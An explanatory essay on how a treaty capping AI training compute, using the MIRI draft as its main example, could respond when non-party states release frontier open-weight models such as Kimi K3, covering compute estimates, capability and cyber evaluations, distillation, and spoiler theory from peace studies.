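# How a treaty capping AI training compute can respond when outside states publish frontier open-weight models

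## Training caps, states outside them and open weights

A treaty capping AI training compute would limit how much computation anyone under the authority of the states that join it (its parties) may use to train a single AI model. No such treaty exists as of December 2026. Researchers have drafted several, mostly because they fear that companies will build systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. The cap would not bind states outside the treaty (non-parties), so a company in one of them could train a larger model and publish it online, where people in the treaty states could download it for free. The parties could then ban their citizens from using the model, pressure the state or the company, restrict trade, change the cap, or abandon it.

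### What a cap counts

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs fit the training data. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, two to compute the output and four to work out the correction. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters for any given token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13).

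In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but that no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute can serve as a proxy because developers can estimate it in advance and because using more of it has been the main source of more capable models in recent years.

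Training compute becomes a less accurate stand-in for ability over time. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that once took 9 × 10^24. A single invention can have a larger effect. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Like the cap, this restriction does not bind states outside the treaty, so researchers there can go on improving their methods.

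### The MIRI draft

Four people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, wrote the draft. It is a useful example because it is the most detailed text of its kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states join later. At first, only those two would sit on its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under the Council would keep the registers and propose changes to the limits.

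No party may permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP within its jurisdiction. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first disclose its code, data and a compute estimate, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the compute the main limit allows, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models already exceeded that limit by mid-2025. Other proposals set different limits.

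Inspectors can find the thousands of specialised chips that frontier training needs, even though they can't see the computation itself. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Under the draft, each party has 120 days from the treaty's start to register every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and bring it into a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab owns. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to their destination.

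The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, they need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban starts. An unregistered cluster of this size could therefore reach the monitored range fairly easily but would be too slow to be a good way to break the ban.

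Registered chips may keep running existing models, which is called inference. To tell inference from forbidden training, inspectors could measure power draw, install cameras, or rerun a sample of declared jobs to see whether the results match. They could also limit the bandwidth between chips, because current training methods need far more of it than inference does.

Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. These estimates assume that the government cooperates, or has at least agreed to inspections. In a state outside the treaty, the coalition would have to rely on satellites and spies. It could put pressure on that state by refusing to sell it chips, then by imposing sanctions, and finally by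 using force.

### Open weights

Weights are the bulk of a model's parameters, and people use the two words almost interchangeably. Once training ends, the model is a very large file of numbers. Most of the leading American companies keep that file on their own servers and sell access to it. They can log what customers do, refuse some of them, correct faults, and switch the model off. An open-weight release gives all of that up. The developer posts the file, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately, train it further, or strip out its refusals of dangerous requests. ("Open source" is often a loose name for the same thing, though strictly it asks for more, such as the training code.)

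Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because files can be copied perfectly and easily. A developer can take down its own page or change the licence on the next version, but neither step affects the copies other people already have, and each holder can pass theirs on. To undo the publication, a government would have to find every copy, including those abroad.

The chip registers don't help much in this case, because they are meant to detect training, which has already happened in another country. Running the trained model takes far less hardware. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and stores most of them in one byte each, which makes a file of roughly 700 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A person could therefore run DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with three times the permitted compute, on a cluster too small to require registration under the draft.

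None of the draft's fifteen articles deals with weights that a non-party publishes after the treaty takes effect. The closest passage is a note on models that are already public by then. In it, Scher and colleagues accept that stopping people from using those models isn't feasible and aim instead to prevent large modifications, which is why the draft limits post-training separately. As the draft defines post-training, that limit would also apply to a foreign model downloaded later. But negotiators can examine the models that are public at the start before they choose a cap, whereas non-parties would keep releasing new ones, and nothing in the treaty would limit how capable those are. Scher and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, by more invasive means.

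### Cheats, leavers, outsiders and firms

Discussions of "defection" from an AI treaty tend to run together four actors with quite different legal positions.

A party that cheats has made a promise and is breaking it, say by training above the cap in a hidden data centre. The draft has most to offer against this actor. Other parties can demand an explanation within five days and request an inspection of the suspected site, with access due within 24 hours of the Council's call. If the Council finds a violation, it can order the state to give up hardware. (There is an oddity in the design: an inspection needs consensus on the Council, so either of its two founding members could block one aimed at itself. The authors rely on American and Chinese intelligence to make up for that.)

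A party can withdraw without violating the treaty if it follows the exit procedure. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues admit that they found no precedent for a withdrawal clause that goes this far. As a warning, they cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and continued its bomb programme under United Nations sanctions.

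A state that never joined the treaty has no obligations under it, whether it opposes the cap, is indifferent to it, or just wants an AI industry. India, Pakistan and Israel, for example, acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A private firm in an outside state is the actor most likely to publish a model, and it is one step further removed from the treaty than its government. Treaties of this kind place duties on governments, which then bind companies through national law. A party that let a firm on its territory train above the cap would be in breach. A non-party need not have such a law, so a firm there may publish without any decision by its government. International law also does not generally treat a private company's conduct as the act of its home state. But a firm often has customers, staff, investors or rented computers within the parties' reach,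 which its government does not.

### What the law allows against a non-party

Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties states the long-standing rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Under Article 35, an obligation arises only if the parties intend it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, the third state's assent to a right is presumed unless it indicates otherwise. Article 37 governs how the parties may later revoke or change these obligations and rights. Article 38 allows for a treaty's rule to become binding on third states more slowly, as customary international law. Custom generally requires widespread practice by states that believe the law demands it, and a new cap on AI training would have no such practice behind it at first.

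A state can consent to a treaty's rules without becoming a full member. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it has declared itself bound by its principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest the same solution for Taiwan under the agreement they propose, which could hardly work without the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

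The parties can still decide how they themselves act toward states that haven't consented to the treaty. Refusing to sell chips to a non-party, for example, imposes no treaty duty on it, however much the refusal harms it. The draft's legal case for using force is weaker. Its parties promise one another not to treat a measured strike on a dangerous AI project as aggression, even when the project is in a non-party. Because that promise can't remove the target's rights under the United Nations Charter, the draft has to rely on self-defence, stretched to cover pre-emptive action. The UN Security Council could impose binding sanctions, as it did on North Korea, because UN members accepted its authority when they joined. However, any permanent member, including the United States and China, could veto them.

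### Where the talks stand

Diplomacy is still far from producing such a treaty. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The two governments then held no official talks for more than two years, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new intergovernmental dialogue.

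At their Washington summit in September, the two governments announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was not clear what sort of incident would justify using the channel. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so its statements are easy to misread beside a draft like MIRI's.) Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

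The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), citing press pool reports, quotes Trump telling Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The firmest result, described afterwards by Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was an understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said the two had not gone into what that meant, if BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports his television interview correctly. No reported outcome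 of either summit includes a limit on training compute. Brookings lists the approach to open-source models among the issues the talks still have to address.

### Which state would be outside

Which outsiders a treaty should plan for depends on who signs it. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expected the next closest actor to take perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

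If China joins the treaty, the likely outsider is a smaller state, probably one that has to import its AI chips. The coalition would control most of the chip supply, and the cap would cover Chinese firms. The parties would have time to notice a large data centre being built, but they would have to watch for companies moving their work to a country that had decided to stay out, or renting computers there.

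If China stayed outside the treaty, its companies could keep publishing the strongest open-weight models in the world, which include Kimi K3 of July 2026. China is also building its own chip industry, though Bessent thinks that effort is probably many years behind. The MIRI draft would have to be rewritten, since it gives China half the seats on its Council and relies on China for half of its inspectors. A coalition of the remaining states would face above-cap models from the first day, published by firms it does not regulate in a country it could not easily coerce. At Shenzhen, however, the American president was the one who rejected regulation, so it is at least as easy to imagine a treaty that China joins and the United States does not.

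## When a published model counts as near or above the cap

Under the simplest test, a foreign open-weight model is above the cap if its developer used more compute to train it than the cap allows. The parties would apply this compute test to their own companies. But training compute is a poor guide to what people can do with a model once they have it, so the parties might want two more tests. Under a capability test, a release matters if the model has the abilities the parties hoped to prevent, however little compute went into it. Under a savings test, a release matters if others can use the model to build a better one with much less compute than they would otherwise need.

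A model can count as near or above the cap when judged by its capabilities but not by its training compute, or the reverse. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, and Epoch's estimate for o1, which it calls speculative, is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. By these estimates, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have stopped o1 and allowed R1. A compute test would also overrate the capabilities of an inefficient model, and Epoch suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are inefficient for their size.

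### The caps on offer

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four specify a compute limit. These are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table uses the estimate for Kimi K3 worked out below.

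| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on a cluster's speed or size | Kimi K3, at roughly 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s | About ten times over the ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | Too close to call |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 | Near the licensing line, far below the ban |
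| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 | Near the licensing line, far below the ban |

The strictest ban has a compute threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest. Most strong open models of the past two years would exceed the cap in the MIRI draft. None of the models discussed here would exceed a cap of 10^27, but the parties would then have to worry about models that approach the forbidden abilities with permitted amounts of compute.

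### Kimi K3's training compute

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 is a mixture of experts, meaning that most of it consists of many small sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token. It has 896 of these experts and uses 16 at a time, plus two that are always on, so about 104 billion parameters are active for each token. Only those active parameters are used to estimate training compute.

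Moonshot used about 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP per training token, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Training on ten trillion tokens would take 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The run would pass 10^24 FLOP after 1.6 trillion tokens and 10^25 after 16 trillion, and it would need 1,600 trillion to reach 10^27.

The model card doesn't give the number of training tokens. Moonshot's report on the previous model, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 15.5 trillion tokens and 32 billion active parameters, which implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Moonshot used the same number of tokens for K3, the total was 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and another half a trillion tokens would have put it over 10^25.

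How much this uncertainty matters depends on the cap. K3 almost certainly exceeds 10^24 FLOP, because developers now train even tiny models on more than 1.6 trillion tokens. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unrelated family of open models, has 0.9 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 5 trillion tokens before any later stages. (That comes to almost 3 × 10^22 FLOP, so even this model would have needed the inspectors' approval under the MIRI draft.) With a cap of 10^25, the answer depends on how many tokens K3 was trained on, which only Moonshot knows for certain. Anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters but can't tell from the file how many training tokens were used.

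The answer also depends on what the treaty counts. The estimate above covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot then trained nine specialised versions of K3, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into a single model. If a treaty added those nine runs to the total, K3 could easily exceed 10^25. If it counted only the longest run, a developer could stay under the cap by splitting the work into several runs and combining the results.

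According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in the same category if it judges the model equally capable. A treaty could apply similar rules to foreign releases, but they would work less well because firms in non-party states have no duty to explain how they trained their models.

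A company smaller than Moonshot can exceed the strictest cap. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a budget of 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days for a Korean model with government backing. At 40% of the chips' peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that is nearly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The cluster is equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get much harder below about 10,000. A treaty body might therefore learn of such a run only when the developer published the model.

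### How better methods move the line

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls by a factor of *k* in ln *k* / ln *r* years. If it falls by a factor of three each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, an ability that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^24 in about 2.7 years (ln 20 / ln 3). At the same rate, a developer could have matched DeepSeek-V3 within the MIRI cap by early 2026, little more than a year after the model's release.

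A more recent figure comes from Moonshot AI, which puts the "overall scaling efficiency" of K3 at about 2.5 times that of K2, released a year earlier. At that rate, the twentyfold fall would take 3.3 years instead of 2.7. This is one company comparing two of its own models, so it can't replace an estimate for the whole field, but it is close to the older trend. It also suggests that efficiency is still improving at scales well above the strictest cap.

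Followers can sometimes reduce the compute needed faster than either rate. If Epoch's guess for o1's training compute is right, DeepSeek came close to o1 within months using a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek already knew that such a model was possible, which spared it some of the search.

A model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and published in 2029 would thus comply with the MIRI cap, yet it might be as good as one that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train now. Under the compute test alone, the parties would have no reason to look at it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a threshold has to fall over time to keep covering the same abilities. Whether the parties should lower it is a separate question, but the trend means they have to rely more each year on testing what models can do when they judge foreign releases.

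### What K3 can do

On general benchmarks, K3 came close to the best closed models on sale at its release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI reports that K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.6% for Fable 5 and 94.1% for Sol. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, K3 scored 42, Fable 5 35 and Sol 39. K3 trailed Fable 5 by a wider margin on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems, where it scored 43.5% without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3%.

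Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort and often in its own software, so these figures probably overstate K3's performance a little. Fable 5 also hit fallbacks on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, which Moonshot concedes may have lowered Fable 5's score. K3 still places near the top in outside rankings. It came third on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article from the week after the launch.

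A treaty body would care more about dangerous abilities, and there K3 was clearly behind the most capable closed models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government testing bodies, jointly examined its hacking skills before the weights were released. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers two tests. In one of them, ExploitBench, a model gets 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser and has to turn them into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best open model before it, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target machine. The most capable closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

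The other test simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders and was designed with a path through it, so the testers conclude only that K3 can attack small, poorly protected systems when someone gives it initial access and directs it to attack.

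One success in ten is a more worrying result for an open model than for a closed one. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July, providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, charged at least $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt that uses all 100 million tokens costs between $300 and $1,500, and an attacker can try again if it fails. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and Moonshot can't add better ones to copies that people have already downloaded.

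The capability test has practical problems of its own. The parties may have very little time to apply it before a foreign model is published. Moonshot released K3's weights eleven days after launching the model. UK AISI and CAISI published their first findings on the seventh day, but they had run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The results also describe K3 as Moonshot shipped it, and further training on hacking tasks may make it better at hacking.

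Experts also disagree about how capable an open model must be before it is dangerous. The Interconnects article argues that even an open release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking skills had alarmed Washington for months, would have done relatively little harm. It adds that this won't remain true of the strongest models, and that it is safer for closed models to stay several months ahead. A treaty that relied on the capability test would have to settle in advance which results count, or its members would argue about each new model.

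### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual way to measure the gap is to take the best open model's score and find how long ago a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. From January to May 2026, open models were an average of four months, or 8 points, behind closed ones. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier measurement found a gap of three months and 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change as a slight widening since October 2025.

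The lag is longer in hacking. In July 2026, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on long attacks, a gap of four to seven months. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a less favourable estimate, putting GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind.

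K3 was released after both Epoch's general measurement and UK AISI's. Interconnects judged that it had cut the overall gap from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. This is one informed observer's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the general scores. Together, these figures support a lag of about four months in general ability and about six in hacking, with no clear evidence that the hacking lag is shrinking.

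Closed models keep improving, so an open model that is four months behind stays behind. If a treaty stopped its parties from training larger models, outsiders who kept up their pace would catch up in four to seven months and then overtake them. Outsiders would probably slow down, but the parties could not count on staying ahead for years. The slowdown would come because some of the outsiders' progress depends on copying the leaders' ideas and training on the leaders' outputs, and a halt would leave them with nothing new to copy.

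For the same reason, a release can be far above the cap and add little to what AI can already do. K3 is ten times over the MIRI limit, but the parties' own companies already had better models, which the draft would let them keep running. K3's release gave everyone a strong model that they could use without supervision and build on.

### How much a release helps the next developer

The savings test is whether a published model lets a developer in a treaty state stay under the cap while reaching a level of ability that would take more compute than the cap allows if the developer started from scratch. If it does, developers can get around the limit without anyone in the treaty state breaking a rule. A developer can save compute in several ways.

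The most direct way is to continue training from the published weights. K3's developer has already paid for perhaps 10^25 FLOP of pre-training, and whoever downloads the model starts from there. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, used an earlier Kimi model to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. On the day K3's weights came out, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced free software for running the model and for training it by trial and error. A month later, Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, described how their company had trained a coding agent on top of K3 and was offering to do the same for customers.

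A developer can also train a different model on the published model's outputs, a method called distillation. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much data takes roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or half a day on 16 H100s. One such model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97.3% for R1. On graduate-level science it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%, and a much smaller version scored only 33.8%. Distillation therefore takes little compute, but it transfers some skills better than others and works poorly when the new model is very small.

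Epoch's best guess is that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of skills severalfold, though probably less than tenfold. The reduction can be far larger for narrow skills, which matters if the danger lies in one of those, such as hacking. Epoch was asking whether developers with little compute can keep up with those that have much more. Under a treaty, the cap would put every developer in the member states in the first group, and they would be distilling from the outsider's model. An open model is also more dependable for this than a closed one, because its developer can't cut off people who harvest its outputs. Thinking Machines, another American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune.

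Developers often publish their methods along with the weights. *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, lists six engineering repositories that Moonshot released under permissive licences, including the code for K3's attention mechanism and the system in which it practised tasks. If another developer could reproduce the whole 2.5-fold gain, a model as good as K2 would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^24, which is almost within the MIRI cap. Some of the gain comes from Moonshot's data, which others don't have, but developers do normally borrow each other's published methods. For example, the developers of the Korean model chose its number of attention heads partly because of findings in the Kimi K2 report, as the *A.X K2 Technical Report* acknowledges.

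A detailed report also saves other developers from repeating failed experiments. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind the GLM models) use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. A cap on single runs doesn't count the compute used on experiments, so a treaty body that looked only at run size would underestimate how much a publication like Moonshot's helps other developers.

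Epoch is sceptical that copied ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because ideas flow in both directions. That seems right for competition between companies, but a smaller saving would be enough to matter for a treaty. A threefold saving would bring training runs that would otherwise need between 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP within the MIRI limit. That range includes K2 and comes close to DeepSeek-V3. This is the hardest of the three tests to apply, because nobody can measure the saving until someone has built the next model.

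### Which treaty rules apply to a downloaded model

A cap on training does not restrict people in a treaty state who download K3 and use it as it is. (Several American agencies have considered restricting the use of Chinese models, but on other legal grounds.)

Further training would count against the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, which for a model of K3's size is enough for about 160 billion tokens. Epoch AI says that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude, and agrees with an outside expert that this much data could meaningfully improve a model. A laboratory could therefore specialise K3 and make it noticeably better at some tasks within the limit, though it could not repeat training on the scale of the original. Trial-and-error training would use up the limit faster, because the model has to generate its own attempts as well as learn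 from them.

Distillation into a new model counts as ordinary training under the draft. The half-day example above uses less than a tenth of the compute at which monitoring begins, so no inspector would see it. In larger, monitored runs, inspectors could notice that the data came from K3, but the draft would need a rule for what they should do about it.

The limit on unregistered clusters affects some users more than others, because the draft counts chips by their capacity for arithmetic, while running a large model depends at least as much on memory. K3's weights take four bits each, so the file is about 1.4 terabytes. Sixteen H100s hold 1.28 terabytes, which is slightly too little. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so sixteen of them hold 2.26 terabytes, more than enough for K3. The H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed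 for sale to China under American export rules, has 96 gigabytes and about 15% of the H100's speed. Twenty H20s could hold K3 and would count as only three H100s.

Newer servers are close to the registration threshold. Chen and colleagues found that K3 doesn't fit on one server of eight B200 chips but does fit on one with eight B300s. That server is about as fast as 18 H100s, so it would need registration. Serving many customers takes more hardware, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to Chinese press reports cited by All About Industries. A company selling access to K3 would therefore have to use a registered site, while a small group with the right hardware could run it unobserved.

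The cluster limit has more effect on people who want to retrain the whole model. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 terabytes for K3, which is the memory of more than 550 H100s. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, which takes little more memory than running the model. The parties could therefore hope to supervise full retraining of K3, but not every modification of it.

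As Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, *A Narrow Path* would instead require developers to get a licence for changes that increase a model's capabilities, regardless of how much compute the changes use. This rule would cover an add-on that made K3 better at hacking but used too little compute to reach the MIRI limit. To enforce it, regulators would have to know that the modified model existed and then test it, but the people they would most want to catch are unlikely to submit it for testing.

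## Spoilers, free riders and ordinary competitors

An outside company might publish a model trained above the cap because its government wants the treaty to fail, or only to win customers. The parties would need to know which, because an offer that brings one government into the treaty may only encourage another to demand more. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in civil wars, where some factions try to wreck a peace agreement and others are only bargaining over its terms.

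### Stedman's theory of spoilers

The political scientist Stephen Stedman introduced the word "spoiler" to the study of peace agreements in a 1997 article. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000), a later version of that article, defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think an emerging peace threatens their power, world view and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. For Stedman, spoilers can exist only once at least two warring parties have publicly committed to a pact. Inside spoilers sign the agreement and then fail to honour it, usually by stealth. Outside spoilers never join, by choice or because the others excluded them, and tend to attack openly.

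Stedman sorts spoilers by what they want. A limited spoiler has a specific demand, such as a share of power or safety for its followers, and may make heavy sacrifices to get it. A total spoiler wants all the power, and nothing will change its mind. A greedy spoiler wants more when it can get more with little sacrifice or risk, and settles for less when it can't.

The outside powers that oversee the peace, whom Stedman calls custodians, need a different response to each type of spoiler. Inducement, which means giving the spoiler what it demands, can work on a limited spoiler if the other factions accept the concessions. Greedy spoilers respond to concessions by asking for more, so they need socialization. The custodians set rules of acceptable behaviour, reward and punish the spoiler according to those rules, and keep trying to persuade it that the rules are worthwhile. Total spoilers need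 coercion. Custodians can defeat them by force or use the "departing-train" strategy, in which the peace process goes ahead on a fixed timetable whether or not the spoilers take part.

Stedman compared five cases from the 1990s, two of which went well. In Mozambique, the United Nations met costly demands from the rebel group RENAMO, a limited spoiler, which then disarmed and entered parliament. In Cambodia, the peace process went ahead with an election that the Khmer Rouge, a total spoiler, had refused to join, which weakened them. The process went badly in Angola, where Stedman classes the rebel group UNITA as a greedy spoiler. Its leader, Jonas Savimbi, lost an election in 1992 and returned to war. Mediators responded by offering him a continued role in negotiations, and about 300,000 people died.

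In Rwanda, the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless the president carried out the peace accords. The threat pressured him, but it also emboldened Hutu extremists who wanted the peacekeepers gone and went on to commit genocide. Stedman calls the theory provisional. It is also hard to apply, because custodians have to work out what a faction wants while it is trying to mislead them.

### Fixed types or opportunities

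Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major, two other political scientists, disagree with Stedman's starting point. E-International Relations' *Identifying Spoiling Behavior and Spoiler Management Strategies*, a student essay that quotes them at length, reports their view that the achievable outcomes determine which type of spoiler appears. The same leader will fight if they expect to gain by it and settle if their prospects are poor. Custodians should therefore study the balance of power before anyone's character.

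Angola fits either theory. Ogutcu Fu, in *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements*, points out that both UNITA and its American backers had expected to win the 1992 election and chose war when they lost, which suggests opportunity. A lasting peace came only in 2002, with American support. But government troops had killed UNITA's leader, Savimbi, six weeks before the signing, so the peace could also be explained by the type of leader he was.

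The theories overlap, since Stedman's greedy spoiler already responds to potential losses and risk. They disagree mainly about whether total spoilers exist. Andrew Reiter's book on 300 civil-war peace agreements, reviewed by Nascimento (2018) in *Peace Processes and the Role of Spoilers*, provides some evidence on how common they are. Reiter found that factions mostly use spoiling as a bargaining tool when other methods have failed, and that it seriously threatens an agreement only in specific circumstances. This favours Greenhill and Major's theory as a starting assumption, though it can't rule out an occasional total spoiler like the Khmer Rouge.

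### From civil wars to a training cap

An above-cap release falls outside Stedman's definition because publishing a model is not violence. Edward Newman and Oliver Richmond, whom the E-International Relations essay also quotes, extend the term "spoiler" to actors who disrupt a peace process by other means, and an above-cap release could fit their definition. Kimi K3 fits neither definition because no treaty existed in July 2026.

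Stedman's distinction between insiders and outsiders applies well here, since it matches the difference between a party that cheats in secret and a non-party that publishes openly. His departing-train strategy, which is to go ahead without the holdout, fits less well. An election can proceed despite one faction's boycott as long as someone protects the voters, but if a cap takes effect while an outside state keeps publishing larger models, people in the treaty states will download them.

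The treaty would also lack a neutral custodian. The parties to a training cap would be judging a state whose companies compete with their own, whereas the UN was not a contestant in the wars it mediated. They would be tempted to call a commercial rival a spoiler and might overlook faults in their own treaty. An article summarised in GSDRC's *peace building and spoilers* argues that imposed or badly designed peace processes can themselves encourage spoiling. A cap that American and Chinese negotiators wrote around their own lead could easily look imposed to everyone else.

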